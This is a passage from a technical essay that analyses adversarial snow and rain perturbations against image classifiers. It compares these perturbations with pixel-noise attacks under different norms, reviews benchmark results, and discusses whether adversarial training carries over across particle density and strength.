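The 74.1% is also odd, because the worst of 1,000 draws can't leave a model more accurate than one draw does, apart from noise. For single random draws, averaged over the same eight attacks, the paper reports 56.4% for ResNet-50, 58.2% for Swin-small, 69.2% for ViT-small and 74.7% for ConvNeXt-V2-tiny. So either the 74.1% comes from a stronger model than most of these, or the paper's "randomized grid search" covers fewer possibilities than redrawing the whole pattern each time. The direction of the result is believable, but the size of the gap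 is hard to rely on.

A rough calculation shows why random search should do much worse than following the gradient when there are many flakes to tune. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to n flake settings, and let the attacker change the settings by an L2 length of ε. For small changes, the increase in loss is the dot product of g with the change. A change along the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖. A random change of the same length doesn't raise it on average, and the standard deviation is only ε‖g‖/√n, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel out.

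With 447 flakes, the gain from a random change has a standard deviation of about 5% of the gradient's gain. The best of 20 random changes is typically 1.9 standard deviations above average, which is about 9% of the gradient's gain. The best of 1,000 is 3.2 above (about 15%) and the best of a million is 4.9 above (about 23%), so each thousandfold increase in the number of tries adds less than the one before.

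With only six settings, as in the rain generator of Hu and colleagues, the best of 1,000 random changes would reach more than 90% of the gain from following the gradient. Optimisation should therefore help much more than random draws in attacks that tune every flake or streak point, but only slightly more in attacks that tune a handful of global settings. The calculation ignores the curvature of the loss, so it is a guide to this pattern and doesn't predict success rates.

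### What this means for ordinary weather

Wang, Ba and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness*, argue that testing defences on random weather is uninformative about the worst case, and that testing them with the same generative model that produced the training images is heavily biased. They propose a common evaluation that uses physics simulators for rain and snow. Their first criticism is sound, but a worst-case score is also nearly uninformative about performance in a typical snowfall.

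In the flake calculation, suppose an image needs half of the gradient's full gain before the classifier gets it wrong. Gradient ascent easily achieves that, but a random snowfall of 447 flakes would have to land more than ten standard deviations above average, which will never happen. An image that needs only a tenth of the full gain is misclassified in about one random snowfall in 60. Both images count equally against the model in a worst-case test, but only the second matters to somebody driving in ordinary snow. Success rates at full strength don't show how many images are of each kind.

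Zhai and colleagues tried to recreate their tuned rain with real water. They photographed a scene, added tuned rain to the photograph, and then used a watering can and an electric fan on the real scene, adjusting the water and wind to match the tuned density and slant. They couldn't reproduce the brightness pattern along each streak. An object detector failed on both the tuned picture and the one with real water. They accept that nobody can control natural rain this way, and say they aimed to show that tuned settings can help identify real rain that causes errors.

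But they did not spray the scene with the water and fan at other settings. Random rain alone made their classifiers wrong on about four images in ten, so a detector might well have failed under an arbitrary spray too.

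## How do sparse flakes and streaks differ from diffuse perturbations?

Tuned snow and rain can be compared with random weather or with tuned pixel noise. Tuned weather and tuned pixel noise both follow the network's gradient, but flakes and streaks change a few pixels a lot, while pixel noise changes nearly all of them slightly. Comparing the two requires a common measure of size, and the usual norms give conflicting results.

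### Two pictures that the norms rank differently

In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, an attack could draw 251 separate flakes of 3 by 3 pixels that each raise all three colour channels by 0.4, or it could raise every value by 8/255, a common limit for strong pixel attacks.

| | Flakes | Uniform change |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 6,777 (4.5%) | 150,528 (100%) |
| L1 | 2,711 | 4,722 |
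| L2 | 32.9 | 12.2 |
| L∞ | 0.4 | 0.031 |

The uniform change is 1.7 times as large as the flakes under L1, but the flakes are 2.7 times as large under L2 and 13 times as large under L∞.

The L1 and L2 norms rank the flakes and the uniform change in opposite orders over a wide range of flake brightness. Raising a share q of the d values by h gives an L1 norm of hqd and an L2 norm of h√(qd). With q = 0.045, the flakes have the same L2 norm as the uniform change when they are 1/√q, or about 4.7, times as bright, which is 0.15 here. They have the same L1 norm when they are 1/q, or about 22, times as bright, which is 0.70. Between 0.15 and 0.70, the flakes are larger than the uniform change under L2 and smaller under L1.

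The norms also don't depend on the location or sign of the changes. If the attacker moved all the altered pixels into one block of about 47 by 48, the norms would stay the same, but the block might cover a dog's whole head, which is easy to recognise under scattered flakes. Adding 8/255 to every value just makes the photograph slightly brighter. Adding 8/255 to some values and subtracting it from others, according to the gradient, gives the same L1, L2 and L∞ norms, yet a perturbation of this kind at half that strength makes a standard ResNet-50 misclassify every picture.

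### Which kind of change raises the loss more

For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. If the attacker may choose δ freely within a limit ε, the largest possible rise is

ε · ‖g‖₁ under an L∞ limit

ε · ‖g‖₂ under an L2 limit

ε · ‖g‖∞ under an L1 limit

An L∞ attack gains a little from changing each value, so it works best when many values matter. An L1 attack can use its whole budget on the few values with the largest gradients, if we ignore the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

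Snow has less freedom than a diffuse perturbation because each flake adds the same amount of white to 27 values at once. Suppose every entry of the gradient has the same size γ and a random sign. A pattern of ±8/255 that matches the signs raises the loss by 4,722γ. Within a flake, most of the effects cancel because the signs differ. If the attacker removes the flakes that would lower the loss and lets each of the others add 0.4 to its values, the flakes together raise the loss by only about 208γ on average. An L∞ attack could do the same by changing each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

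Tuned snow reduces a standard ResNet-50 to 0.1% accuracy, although this calculation predicts a weak attack. The calculation probably underestimates the effect of flakes, because neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign and because the linear approximation is unreliable for a jump of 0.4. A network can respond to a bright dot in ways that its gradient on the clean photograph doesn't predict.

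### How networks handle snow without training on it

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the networks below in 2023. The pixel attack has an L∞ limit of 4/255, and the snow is at medium strength. Gabor is included because it generates striped patterns in nearly the same way as Snow generates flakes.

| Network | Clean images | Pixel attack | Snow | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
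| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 15.6% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L∞ at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| ViT-base, trained on L∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 27.1% | 19.5% |
| Swin-base, standard training | 85.3% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 32.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, standard training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
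| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.2% | 29.9% |

Training a ResNet-50 on pixel changes raises its accuracy under tuned snow from almost nothing to about 15%. During training, an L2 limit of 5 allows only five of the 251 flakes in the example above, and an L∞ limit of 8/255 doesn't allow even one at that brightness. So some of the protection extends to images far outside these limits, though the two networks trained this way keep less than 30% of their clean accuracy under tuned snow.

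Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training because its average over the eight attacks is higher (13.9% against 10.0%). The difference comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where the L2-trained network scores 39.7% and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, L2 training averages 10.2% and L∞ training 10.4%. The advice is sound for a defender worried about JPEG-like changes, but on Snow the two networks are practically tied.

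The ConvNeXt and the ViT do about twice as well as the ResNet-50s. They are larger and more modern, and were trained at half the L∞ limit, so it isn't clear from the table which of these differences helps. Adversarial training also lowers the ConvNeXt's accuracy on clean images somewhat. An undefended ConvNeXt of about the same size scores 83.8%.

DINOv2's 14.2% is less trustworthy than the scores of the adversarially trained networks. The stronger attacks on pixel values cut its accuracy to 0.0%, but took only about five points from the L∞-trained ResNet-50 at 4/255. DINOv2's PGD scores were already suspicious because its accuracy barely moved, from 16.7% to 14.4%, as the L∞ limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255. The ResNet-50's fell from 46.8% to 23.9%, as expected when the limit quadruples. The Snow attack may also miss damaging images, as PGD did, but the stronger attacks can't check this because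 they work only on pixel changes.

Pixel training helps against snow on some networks but does almost nothing on others. An exception to the trend comes from the separate test on 1,000 images, where the L∞-trained Swin-small kept 53.8% accuracy against pixel noise tuned on it but only about 3% under tuned snow, no better than the undefended ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 scored even lower in the main benchmark, so a harsher test can't explain Swin-small's low score.

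These are all 2023 results for networks from 2023 or earlier, and the ranking of networks may well have changed since then.

### Would training on sparse pixel attacks work better?

If sparseness is the important difference, training on L1 attacks should protect against snow better than training on L∞ attacks. The budgets Kang and colleagues used favour this idea. They trained networks at limits of up to 32 for L∞, 4,800 for L2 and 612,000 for L1 on pixel values from 0 to 255, which are about 0.125, 18.8 and 2,400 on a scale from 0 to 1.

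| Largest training limit | Flakes of the example that fit | Does the uniform change of 8/255 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ = 0.125 | 0 | yes |
| L2 = 18.8 | 82 | yes |
| L1 = 2,400 | 222 | no |

However, their L1 attack is less like snow than this suggests. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which at each step pushes the values with the largest gradients all the way to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out. It then averages the pictures from all the steps. A value chosen in a tenth of the steps therefore moves only a tenth of the way, and the finished picture can contain faint changes to many values. The attack also chooses its own positions, treats each colour channel separately and may darken pixels, whereas snow adds coherent bright dots at random places.

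Kang and colleagues' evidence about L1 training is mostly indirect. A network trained on L1 attacks of size 306,000 had a UAR of 87 against L1 attacks and 59 against L∞ attacks, so some of the protection carried over from sparse changes to diffuse ones. In 2019 they concluded that networks trained on different Lp attacks give highly correlated results on other attacks. This means the same attacks are hard for all of these networks, which is some evidence against a special advantage of L1 training on snow. But one network could still do better than another by the same margin on every attack.

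The published code includes ResNet-50 models trained on each attack, so anyone can run Snow against the L1-trained and L∞-trained ones. A fair comparison would use models with similar accuracy on clean images, since strong training of either kind lowers that accuracy, and would run the attack for many steps. Kang and colleagues cite an L∞-trained model that looked robust to L2 changes but proved much less robust after a million PGD steps. They warn that protection may carry over less than their own 200-step results suggest.

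In 2019, Kang and colleagues found that training on sparse and diffuse perturbations together worked badly. At each training step, they generated an L∞ and an L1 adversarial image and updated the network on whichever had the higher loss. At large budgets, the network reached 86% and 87% accuracy on its training images under the two attacks, but only 22% and 16% on new images. Networks trained on one of the attacks alone reached 63% and 59%. At half the L1 budget and a smaller L∞ budget, joint training still scored lower than L1 training alone against both attacks. Against the L∞ attack, which only the joint network had trained on, joint training scored 44 in UAR, compared with 59 for L1 training alone.

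Meta Noise Generation, a later method, did better on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. It trains a second network to produce perturbations that make the classifier robust to several Lp attacks together. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, its average score over the eight attacks was 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L∞ training. (Their main text reports a rise from 21.4%, but that is the score of the L2-trained network, the weaker of the two baselines.) Seven of the eight attacks have nothing to do with snow, so it is uncertain how much of the gain applies to snow.

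### Snow improves where fog does not

In the 2020 benchmark, the best L2-trained network had a mean UAR of 50.7 over the six attacks, compared with 42.3 for the best L∞-trained network and 14.0 for a normally trained one. Kang and colleagues found that L2 training helped against every attack except Fog. The number of altered pixels doesn't explain this exception, because Fog covers nearly the whole picture, as pixel noise does, while Snow touches fewer pixels and was easier to defend against with the same training. Fog's changes are much bigger than those of pixel noise. A fog that adds 0.2 to every value has an L2 norm of about 78, four times the largest L2 limit in their training. Fog is also smooth, and it lowers the contrast of the whole scene, which pixel noise doesn't do.

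Kang and colleagues also tested networks trained on ordinary augmented images, without adversarial examples. AugMix roughly doubled the UAR against Snow, from 11.9 to 24.7, though the absolute gain was modest. Average accuracy over the six attack strengths rose from 8.1% to 16.8%. Because UAR favours weak attacks, the gain may come largely from light snow.

Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise inside a square patch of the training image, did not help against Snow. AugMix worked better, although it mixes several altered copies of the whole photograph, which has no obvious resemblance to snow. Patch Gaussian is more like sparse changes than AugMix is, in that its noise is confined to one region, so strong local disturbances in training images are evidently not enough to protect against Snow.

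### Rain streaks against pixel noise

Zhai and colleagues compared their tuned rain with tuned pixel noise. They made both on Inception v3, and the noise fooled it about as often as the rain did. Of the six other networks in the table below, three are ordinary, and the three with "ens" in their names had gone through ensemble adversarial training, meaning they trained on pixel changes made against several other networks. The first two columns of figures use the same momentum optimiser for noise and rain. The last two give the best result for each network from any noise variant and any rain variant.

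| Share of images misclassified | Noise, momentum | Rain, momentum | Best noise | Best rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 47.1% | 54.3% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.4% | 50.1% | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| Xception | 47.7% | 62.5% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Inception v3 ens3 | 15.9% | 65.7% | 29.6% | 69.8% |
| Inception v3 ens4 | 16.3% | 68.2% | 31.9% | 69.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 ens | 7.0% | 59.2% | 22.0% | 63.3% |

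When each attack uses its best variant, rain beats noise by a few points on the ordinary networks. On the networks with ensemble adversarial training, rain leads by about 40 points, or 50 with the momentum optimiser.

Whether this makes rain the stronger attack depends on the budgets. Zhai and colleagues kept the default settings of the earlier noise attacks, for which an L∞ limit of 16/255 is customary. On a 299-by-299 image, noise at that limit has an L1 norm of about 16,800 and an L2 norm of about 32. The raindrops have an average brightness of 0.85. With 447 drops, kernel weights at their cap and streaks of 11 points, a length invented for this calculation, the rain would have an L1 norm of about 3,800, an L2 norm of about 31 and an L∞ norm of 0.3. The two attacks are then about the same size under L2, but the noise is 4.5 times as large under L1 and the rain is nearly five times as large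 under L∞. With streaks three times as long, the rain would have an L2 norm of about 54, clearly larger than that of the noise.

These budgets are upper limits, which an attack need not reach. OpenAI shows a photograph altered by one strong attack with a large budget, against three networks of increasing robustness. The picture looks most distorted when the network is well defended, because the attack uses its full budget only when needed. Zhai and colleagues made all their pictures on an undefended network, so the actual amounts of rain and noise may both be below the limits.

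The gap appears only on the defended networks, which were given the same pictures as the others, so the budgets can't explain it. These networks had trained on pixel noise, so the noise attack resembles what they learned, while the rain attack is new to them. The 65.7% against 15.9% on Inception v3 ens3 therefore reflects how narrow the defence is, and is little guide to how strong rain is against an undefended network. Zhai and colleagues' results on object detectors, which had no such defence, are consistent with this reading. On the COCO photographs, tuned rain cut a detector's score from 43.8 to 2.2, and the better of two noise attacks cut it to 3.3. On the KITTI driving scenes, the score fell from 74.6 to 5.6 with rain and 8.7 with noise.

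Random rain might account for much of the 65.7%. Zhai and colleagues give no random-rain figures for the defended networks, but results from Kaufmann and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Under their eight untuned attacks, the standard ResNet-50 kept 73% of its clean accuracy and the L∞-trained one kept 74%, so pixel training made little difference to untuned disturbances apart from lowering accuracy on clean images. If the same holds for rain, random rain would fool the defended networks about as often as the ordinary ones, on 40% to 45% of images, and tuning on another network would add some 15 to 25 points. That gain would still be more than the noise attack with momentum achieves in total on any of the three defended networks, except perhaps at the lower end of the estimate.

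Kaufmann and colleagues found the same pattern for snow when they tuned pixel noise and snow on a ResNet-50 and tested both on other networks.

| Accuracy | Clean images | Noise tuned on ResNet-50 | Snow tuned on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Swin-small, trained on L∞ | 71.1% | 70.6% | 48.4% |

After L∞ training, Swin-small lost only half a point of accuracy to noise transferred from another network, but 23 points to snow from the same network, as much as the undefended ViT lost. The size of this gap again depends on the chosen attack budgets, and the noise is fairly mild if it uses the benchmark's medium limit of 4/255. Even so, two groups using different particles and networks found that training on pixel noise protects against transferred noise but hardly at all against transferred weather.

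### Hidden evidence, false edges or the task

In the streak attack, the particles only brighten what is behind them, so the detail survives except where pixel values clip to white. Hiding parts of the object therefore can't explain much of the damage from this attack. Detail hidden by particles should also be missing for every network, yet tuned snow reduces the accuracy of the network used to tune it far more than that of any other. Hiding probably matters more for drops on a lens and for large patches of snow on a road sign.

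Particles may instead add false edges. In the worked example, each flake has 12 pixel borders where the brightness jumps by 0.4, which makes about 3,000 in the whole picture. The uniform change adds none except at the rim of the image. Noise that adds or subtracts 8/255 at random creates about 50,000 jumps in each colour channel, but each is only 0.063. A network trained on pixel noise may have learned to ignore tiny jumps but would still treat a jump of 0.4 as a real edge. This explanation fits the results on transferred rain and snow well. It fits the white-box results less well, in which the same kind of training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy against snow from 0.1% to 15.6%.

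The comparison between Snow and Gabor suggests that the shape of the particles matters as well as their sparseness. The undefended Swin-base does much better against Gabor (32.0%) than against Snow (4.3%), while the L∞-trained ConvNeXt does better against Snow (30.2%) than against Gabor (12.8%). Sparseness alone is therefore not enough to predict which networks will cope with an attack. However, shape may not be the only cause of the difference, because the flakes have an L2 limit and the Gabor patterns have an L∞ limit.

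If hidden regions or false edges were the main problem, training on them should help. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training photograph onto another, creating both, but it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under Snow from 0.1% to only 3.0%. Unlike an attacker, however, CutMix picks its rectangles at random. In 2020, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik proposed adversarial training on rectangular occlusions placed where they do the most harm. Kang and colleagues describe the tests of this defence as narrow, because they used altered eyeglass frames against face recognition and patches on stop signs. Success in those tests would not guarantee protection against snow, because a network can learn to rely on the regions outside a rectangle, whereas snow affects every region.

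The task matters too. In motion estimation, Schmalfuss and colleagues found the opposite pattern: the networks that best resist pixel changes often do worst under snow. This doesn't contradict the ResNet-50 results, because they compare one architecture with and without adversarial training, while Schmalfuss and colleagues compared different architectures. A motion estimator also has to give an answer at every pixel, and a flake moves between the two frames. A network that reports the flake's motion is partly right, though the benchmark counts it as an error. A classifier gives a single label for the whole picture, which no flake should affect.

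## Does training at one particle density protect at others?

Training on pixel attacks protects a ResNet-50 only a little against tuned snow, and the more direct defence is to train on tuned snow itself. The defender has to choose the snow's strength (ε), the number of flakes and their appearance, and an attacker can then change any of these. Protection might carry over to another ε but not to another number of flakes, or to flakes of another size or direction, so each needs its own evidence. There is good evidence on ε. None of the training experiments on snow or rain described so far varies only the number of particles, so the case for density rests on an argument about perturbation sets and on the results for ε.

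### Heavier snow includes lighter snow

Let S_n(x) be the set of all pictures that an attacker can make from a photograph x with n flakes. The attacker may put each flake anywhere and give it any brightness from 0 up to a cap. Take a picture with 100 flakes and add 300 more with a brightness of zero. The picture looks the same, but it now counts as a picture with 400 flakes. So for any two numbers of flakes m ≤ n,

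S_m(x) ⊆ S_n(x)

The worst picture in a larger set is at least as bad as the worst picture in a smaller set inside it. Every model f therefore satisfies

worst-case accuracy of f at m flakes ≥ worst-case accuracy of f at n flakes

This holds whether or not the model has trained on snow. It also holds if all the flakes share one L2 limit, as in the 2023 benchmark, because flakes set to zero add nothing to the norm. The same reasoning applies to strength, since Kaufmann and colleagues define the perturbation set by ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If the flakes are in the same places, the set at ε = 25 contains the sets at 15 and 10.

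Suppose a model trained on 400 flakes has a worst-case accuracy of 60% at that density. Its worst-case accuracy at 100 flakes is then at least 60%, but a model trained on 100 flakes might reach 80% there, and the first model would not necessarily match that. Robustness at 100 flakes doesn't guarantee any robustness at 400, so the second model could have 0% accuracy at the higher density.

### Where the argument breaks down

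Benchmark snow falls at random places, and the attacker can't move it. If a program draws 400 places for one attack and 100 for another, the 400 will almost never include all of the 100, so a light snowfall may fool the model on a photograph where the heavy one fails. The argument still holds on average, because drawing 400 places and keeping a random 100 gives the same distribution as drawing 100 directly. In each such pair, the attacker can do anything with the heavy snowfall that it can do with the light one. If the attacker always finds the best brightness values, average accuracy over many snowfalls can't be lower at the lower density.

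If flakes have a minimum brightness, protection at one density need not carry over to a lower one. Take a strip of four cells in which every flake has a brightness of exactly 1 and no two flakes share a cell. Four pictures have one flake and six have two, with no overlap between the groups, so a model could get all the two-flake pictures right and all the one-flake pictures wrong. If flakes may also have a brightness of 0, the two-flake set grows to eleven pictures, because it now includes the four one-flake pictures and the clean strip.

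An attack with too few steps keeps some flakes lit, as a minimum brightness would. Kaufmann and colleagues run snow for 100 steps with a step size of 0.1. If each step has length 0.1 in the L2 norm, the flake settings can't end up more than 10 away from where they started. For an attack that starts with 400 equally bright flakes at the limit of 15, switching off three-quarters of them means moving 15 × √0.75, or 13.0. The attack therefore can't reach the picture with 100 flakes, even though the perturbation set contains it. At most 100/225 of the flakes, or 44%, can go dark.

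The problem is probably worse in training, where attacks use fewer steps. Kang and colleagues' 10-step training attack can move a flake setting less than a quarter as far as their 200-step test attack. The training pictures will therefore mostly have about as many visible flakes as the program initially scattered, and the model will see few pictures with sparse flakes.

A test might well find that a model does worse at a lower density than at the one it trained on. If flakes can fade to zero, the true worst case at the lower density can't be more damaging on average than at the higher one, so the result would mean that the attack at the higher density missed damaging pictures. A tester who sees this should strengthen the attack before drawing conclusions about the model.

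### What training on snow achieves at each strength

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 for 90 passes over the data. They drew the training strengths at random between 0 and a maximum ε′, then tested the models at fixed strengths. Each ATA value in the table is the best accuracy that any model trained on the attack reached at one test strength, from the weakest (top row) to the strongest (bottom row).

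| Snow, ε | Snow, ATA | Fog, ε | Fog, ATA | L∞ pixel changes, ε | L∞ pixel changes, ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 84.0 | 128 | 85.8 | 1 | 84.6 |
| 0.125 | 81.1 | 256 | 83.8 | 2 | 82.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.7 | 512 | 79.0 | 4 | 76.2 |
| 2 | 65.6 | 2048 | 68.4 | 8 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 59.5 | 4096 | 67.9 | 16 | 40.1 |
| 8 | 41.2 | 8192 | 64.7 | 32 | 12.9 |

Training on snow greatly improves accuracy against snow attacks. Averaged over the six snow strengths, ATA is 68.2%, compared with 8.1% for a normally trained network. At the weakest strength, the best snow-trained model scores within three points of the normal network's 86.7% on clean images.

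Snow-trained models lose about 43 points between the weakest and the strongest snow, while fog-trained models lose only 21 over the same range of fog. When the fog quadruples from 2048 to 8192, fog-trained models lose less than four points. Yet fog was the one attack in the 2020 benchmark that L2 pixel training did not help against. Networks can apparently learn to handle fog quite easily, but only by training on fog. The small loss may also arise because the fog program's pictures don't get much more damaging at the higher settings.

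ATA can't show by itself whether one model did well at all six strengths or whether six specialists did well at one each. Here are two invented sets of results for a pair of models:

| | Weak snow | Strong snow |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: trained on weak snow | 84 | 5 |
| Case A: trained on strong snow | 50 | 41 |
| Case B: trained on weak snow | 84 | 35 |
| Case B: trained on strong snow | 80 | 41 |

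ATA is 84 and 41 in both cases, but protection carries over much better in case B.

If the 2020 attack can produce all of its weaker snow patterns at higher strengths too, the model that scores 41.2% at ε = 8 must score at least 41.2% at the five weaker strengths. Its unforeseen attack robustness (UAR) score against Snow would then be at least 60 out of 100. The 2020 attack may not meet this condition, because its renderer seems to use ε to scale the snow and not to limit the flake settings.

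### Which training strengths carry over

In the 2019 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues found that the best training strength ε′ for a given test strength ε is larger than ε. They explain that training draws the strength of each attack at random up to ε′, so the average is only ε′/2. If 8 was also the largest maximum they used for training on snow, the 41.2% probably understates how well snow training can protect at that strength.

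For L∞ pixel attacks, the published scores allow a more exact answer. Kang and colleagues give the clean accuracy and the L∞ score of six models trained at different maximum strengths. Multiplying each UAR by the sum of the ATA values gives the model's total accuracy over the six test strengths. No model can score above the ATA at any strength, so subtracting the ATA values up to the training strength leaves a minimum for the stronger attacks. (This assumes that an attack never raises a model's accuracy above its clean accuracy.)

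| Maximum ε′ in training | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy over six L∞ strengths | Mean accuracy at strengths above ε′, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 4.4% | – |
| 1 | 86.2% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 85.5% | 36.2% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 83.9% | 43.6% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 79.8% | 49.9% | no useful minimum |
| 16 | 74.5% | 53.9% | no useful minimum |
| 32 | 70.8% | 53.3% | – |

The model trained at a maximum of 1 averages at least 16.7% accuracy on attacks 2 to 32 times as strong. The undefended network averages at most 4.4% on those attacks, and the best models for those strengths average 55.6%. Training on weaker attacks therefore gives some protection against stronger ones, with at least 24% of the gain that training at the right strength would give.

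Training against strong attacks protects almost completely against weaker ones. The model trained at 32 has a clean accuracy of 70.8%, so its six accuracies can't add up to more than 332. They add up to about 320, which means it loses very little to weak attacks, and its accuracy at ε = 1 must lie between 58% and 71%. A model trained at that strength reaches 84.6%. The strongly trained model does worse at ε = 1 because it has become a worse classifier in general.

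OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its summary of the work. In its example, accuracy against the L∞ attack peaks at a training strength of 8, because that is enough to defend against the attack and stronger training only lowers accuracy on clean images.

The loss also shows up in tests with no attacker. In 2019, Kang and colleagues tested their adversarially trained models on 19 kinds of random corruption, each at five levels of severity. Training on small distortions generally raised average accuracy compared with an undefended model, and training on large ones often lowered it, mostly because clean accuracy fell. As the JPEG attacks used in training grew stronger, models resisted JPEG attacks better but handled ordinary JPEG compression worse, although they still did better than normally trained models. Almost every adversarially trained model did worse than the undefended one in random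 fog and under changes of brightness or contrast. A classifier trained for heavy snowfall should therefore also be tested on images taken in overcast weather.

Snow probably follows the same pattern as L∞, because the training procedure is the same. Training with a maximum of ε′ = 8 covers all snow strengths up to that level, but few images have very light snow. Half have snow weaker than ε = 4, and about 3% have snow weaker than 0.25.

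### From brighter flakes to more flakes

These results may not apply directly to denser snow, because extra flakes cover parts of the photograph that were clear before, whereas brighter flakes make sharper edges in the same places. The two changes can still have the same L2 norm. For n equally bright flakes, the norm grows with the square root of n, so the step from ε = 10 to ε = 25 in the 2023 benchmark corresponds to 6.25 times as many flakes of the same brightness.

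Whether protection carries over to higher densities depends on how far the true label's score is above the runner-up's and how much each flake can reduce that lead. Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each label a raw score, called a logit. Suppose the true label's logit is 6 higher than the runner-up's, and each flake at full brightness can cut that lead by 0.01. Then 400 flakes cut it by 4, and the model is still right. At 600 flakes the lead is gone, and at 800 the attack succeeds.

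Training on 400 flakes can make this photograph safe by increasing the lead or by reducing the effect of each flake. If the effect falls to 0.001 per flake, the model withstands almost 6,000 flakes. Both changes give the same accuracy at 400 flakes, and only a test at a higher density can distinguish them. A high score at the training density is therefore weak evidence of robustness to heavier snow, even if the attack is strong.

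The result also depends on the budget. If the flakes share a fixed L2 limit, doubling their number makes each one dimmer by a factor of √2, and the total effect rises only from 4 to 5.7. The model now classifies the same photograph correctly with 800 flakes. A study that doubled the number of flakes under the benchmark's L2 limit could therefore report that protection carries over well, even for a model that would fail if the flakes kept their brightness.

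The calculation assumes that the effects of flakes add up, which is least plausible when flakes cover much of the picture. In the available measurements, attacks with more streaks fooled an undefended Inception v3 more often, but no model in that test had trained on rain.

### Limiting how far the logits move

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, turn the idea of limiting the effect on the logits into a training method. Their theorem compares a model's losses L₁ and L₂ under two attacks with perturbation sets C₁ and C₂, where L₁ is the larger. If h(x) is the list of logits for a photograph x, then with high probability

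L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · mean over x of ( max over x′ in C₁ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ + max over x′ in C₂ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ) + D

M measures how fast the loss can change with the logits, and D is a sampling error that shrinks with more photographs. Two attacks can differ greatly in the damage they do only if at least one can move the logits far.

The theorem doesn't require one set to contain the other, unlike an earlier bound that Dai and other colleagues published in 2022. For two snow densities with flakes that can fade to zero, containment helps. The lighter snow includes the clean photograph, so its loss is at least the clean loss, and the second term in the bracket can go. For cross-entropy, M is √2. If heavy snow can move the logits by a distance of 0.5, its loss is at most 0.7 higher than that of light snow. If it can move them by 3, the bound is 4.2, which is close to the loss of 4.6 from guessing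 among 100 classes and so tells a defender very little. (Strictly, the theorem also needs a loss with an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks unless one cuts it off at some value.)

Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the largest distance an attack can move the logits. Ordinary adversarial training does little to reduce the attack's effect further once the attack can no longer change the label, but the penalty keeps reducing it. In the flake example, the penalty favours the solution with small effects over the one with a big lead, so it might improve protection against denser snow. This would need testing, because the penalty is computed only for the attack used in training.

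In their tests, a defender meets new attacks one after another. The defender trains for 100 passes over the data on the attacks known at the start, then fine-tunes the model for 10 passes when a new attack appears. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a set with ten ImageNet classes. On a sequence of L2 pixel changes, StAdv (which warps the image) and ReColor (which shifts its colours), the penalty raised union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack in the group, by 5.48%. In other tests of fine-tuning, the gain was up to 7.85%. A penalty that takes less computation, because it uses random noise instead of an attack, helped in the first stage of training but was not enough to preserve robustness during fine-tuning.

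The study includes snow as one of its twelve attack types, at the benchmark's medium strength. Some experiments take a model trained on one attack and fine-tune it on a stronger version of the same attack. For snow on ImageNet-sized pictures, the benchmark's limit rises from 15 at medium strength to 25 at high strength, which corresponds to 2.8 times as many flakes at equal brightness. On CIFAR-10 the limit rises only from 4 to 5, which corresponds to 1.6 times as many flakes and makes for a fairly easy test.

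The nesting argument is encouraging for a defender who updates a model in this way. Fine-tuning on a new kind of attack can destroy protection against the old one, as Dai and colleagues show for fine-tuning on StAdv after L2 training. But if the new attack is just denser snow, it includes the old snow, so worst-case accuracy on the old snow can't fall below worst-case accuracy on the new. It can still fall below its level before the update.

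### Flakes of another size or direction

The nesting argument works for density because a flake can fade away. It doesn't carry over to size, because fading a 6 by 6 pixel flake doesn't shrink it to 3 by 3. However, four 3 by 3 flakes arranged in a square make one 6 by 6 flake. If the attacker can place flakes freely, the pictures with 400 small flakes therefore include every picture with 100 large ones. Short streaks in a row also make a long streak. Training on many small particles with free positions could in principle cover larger ones, but training on large particles doesn't cover small ones.

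This hardly ever happens when flakes are placed at random. If 251 flakes fall on a 224-by-224 picture, the chance that a particular position next to a given flake also holds a flake is about 0.5%. The chance that three particular neighbouring positions all hold flakes is about one in eight million. Training images with randomly placed small flakes will therefore effectively never contain a large one.

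Training on the 2020 version of the benchmark attack, which tunes direction as well as brightness, exposes a model to snow from many directions. Training on the 2023 version, which tunes only brightness, is less likely to teach it that flakes can have another shape. After training on random snow, the motion-estimation model RAFT improved less against tuned rain than against tuned snow, so a change of particle seems to weaken the protection.

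### Snow training and other kinds of attack

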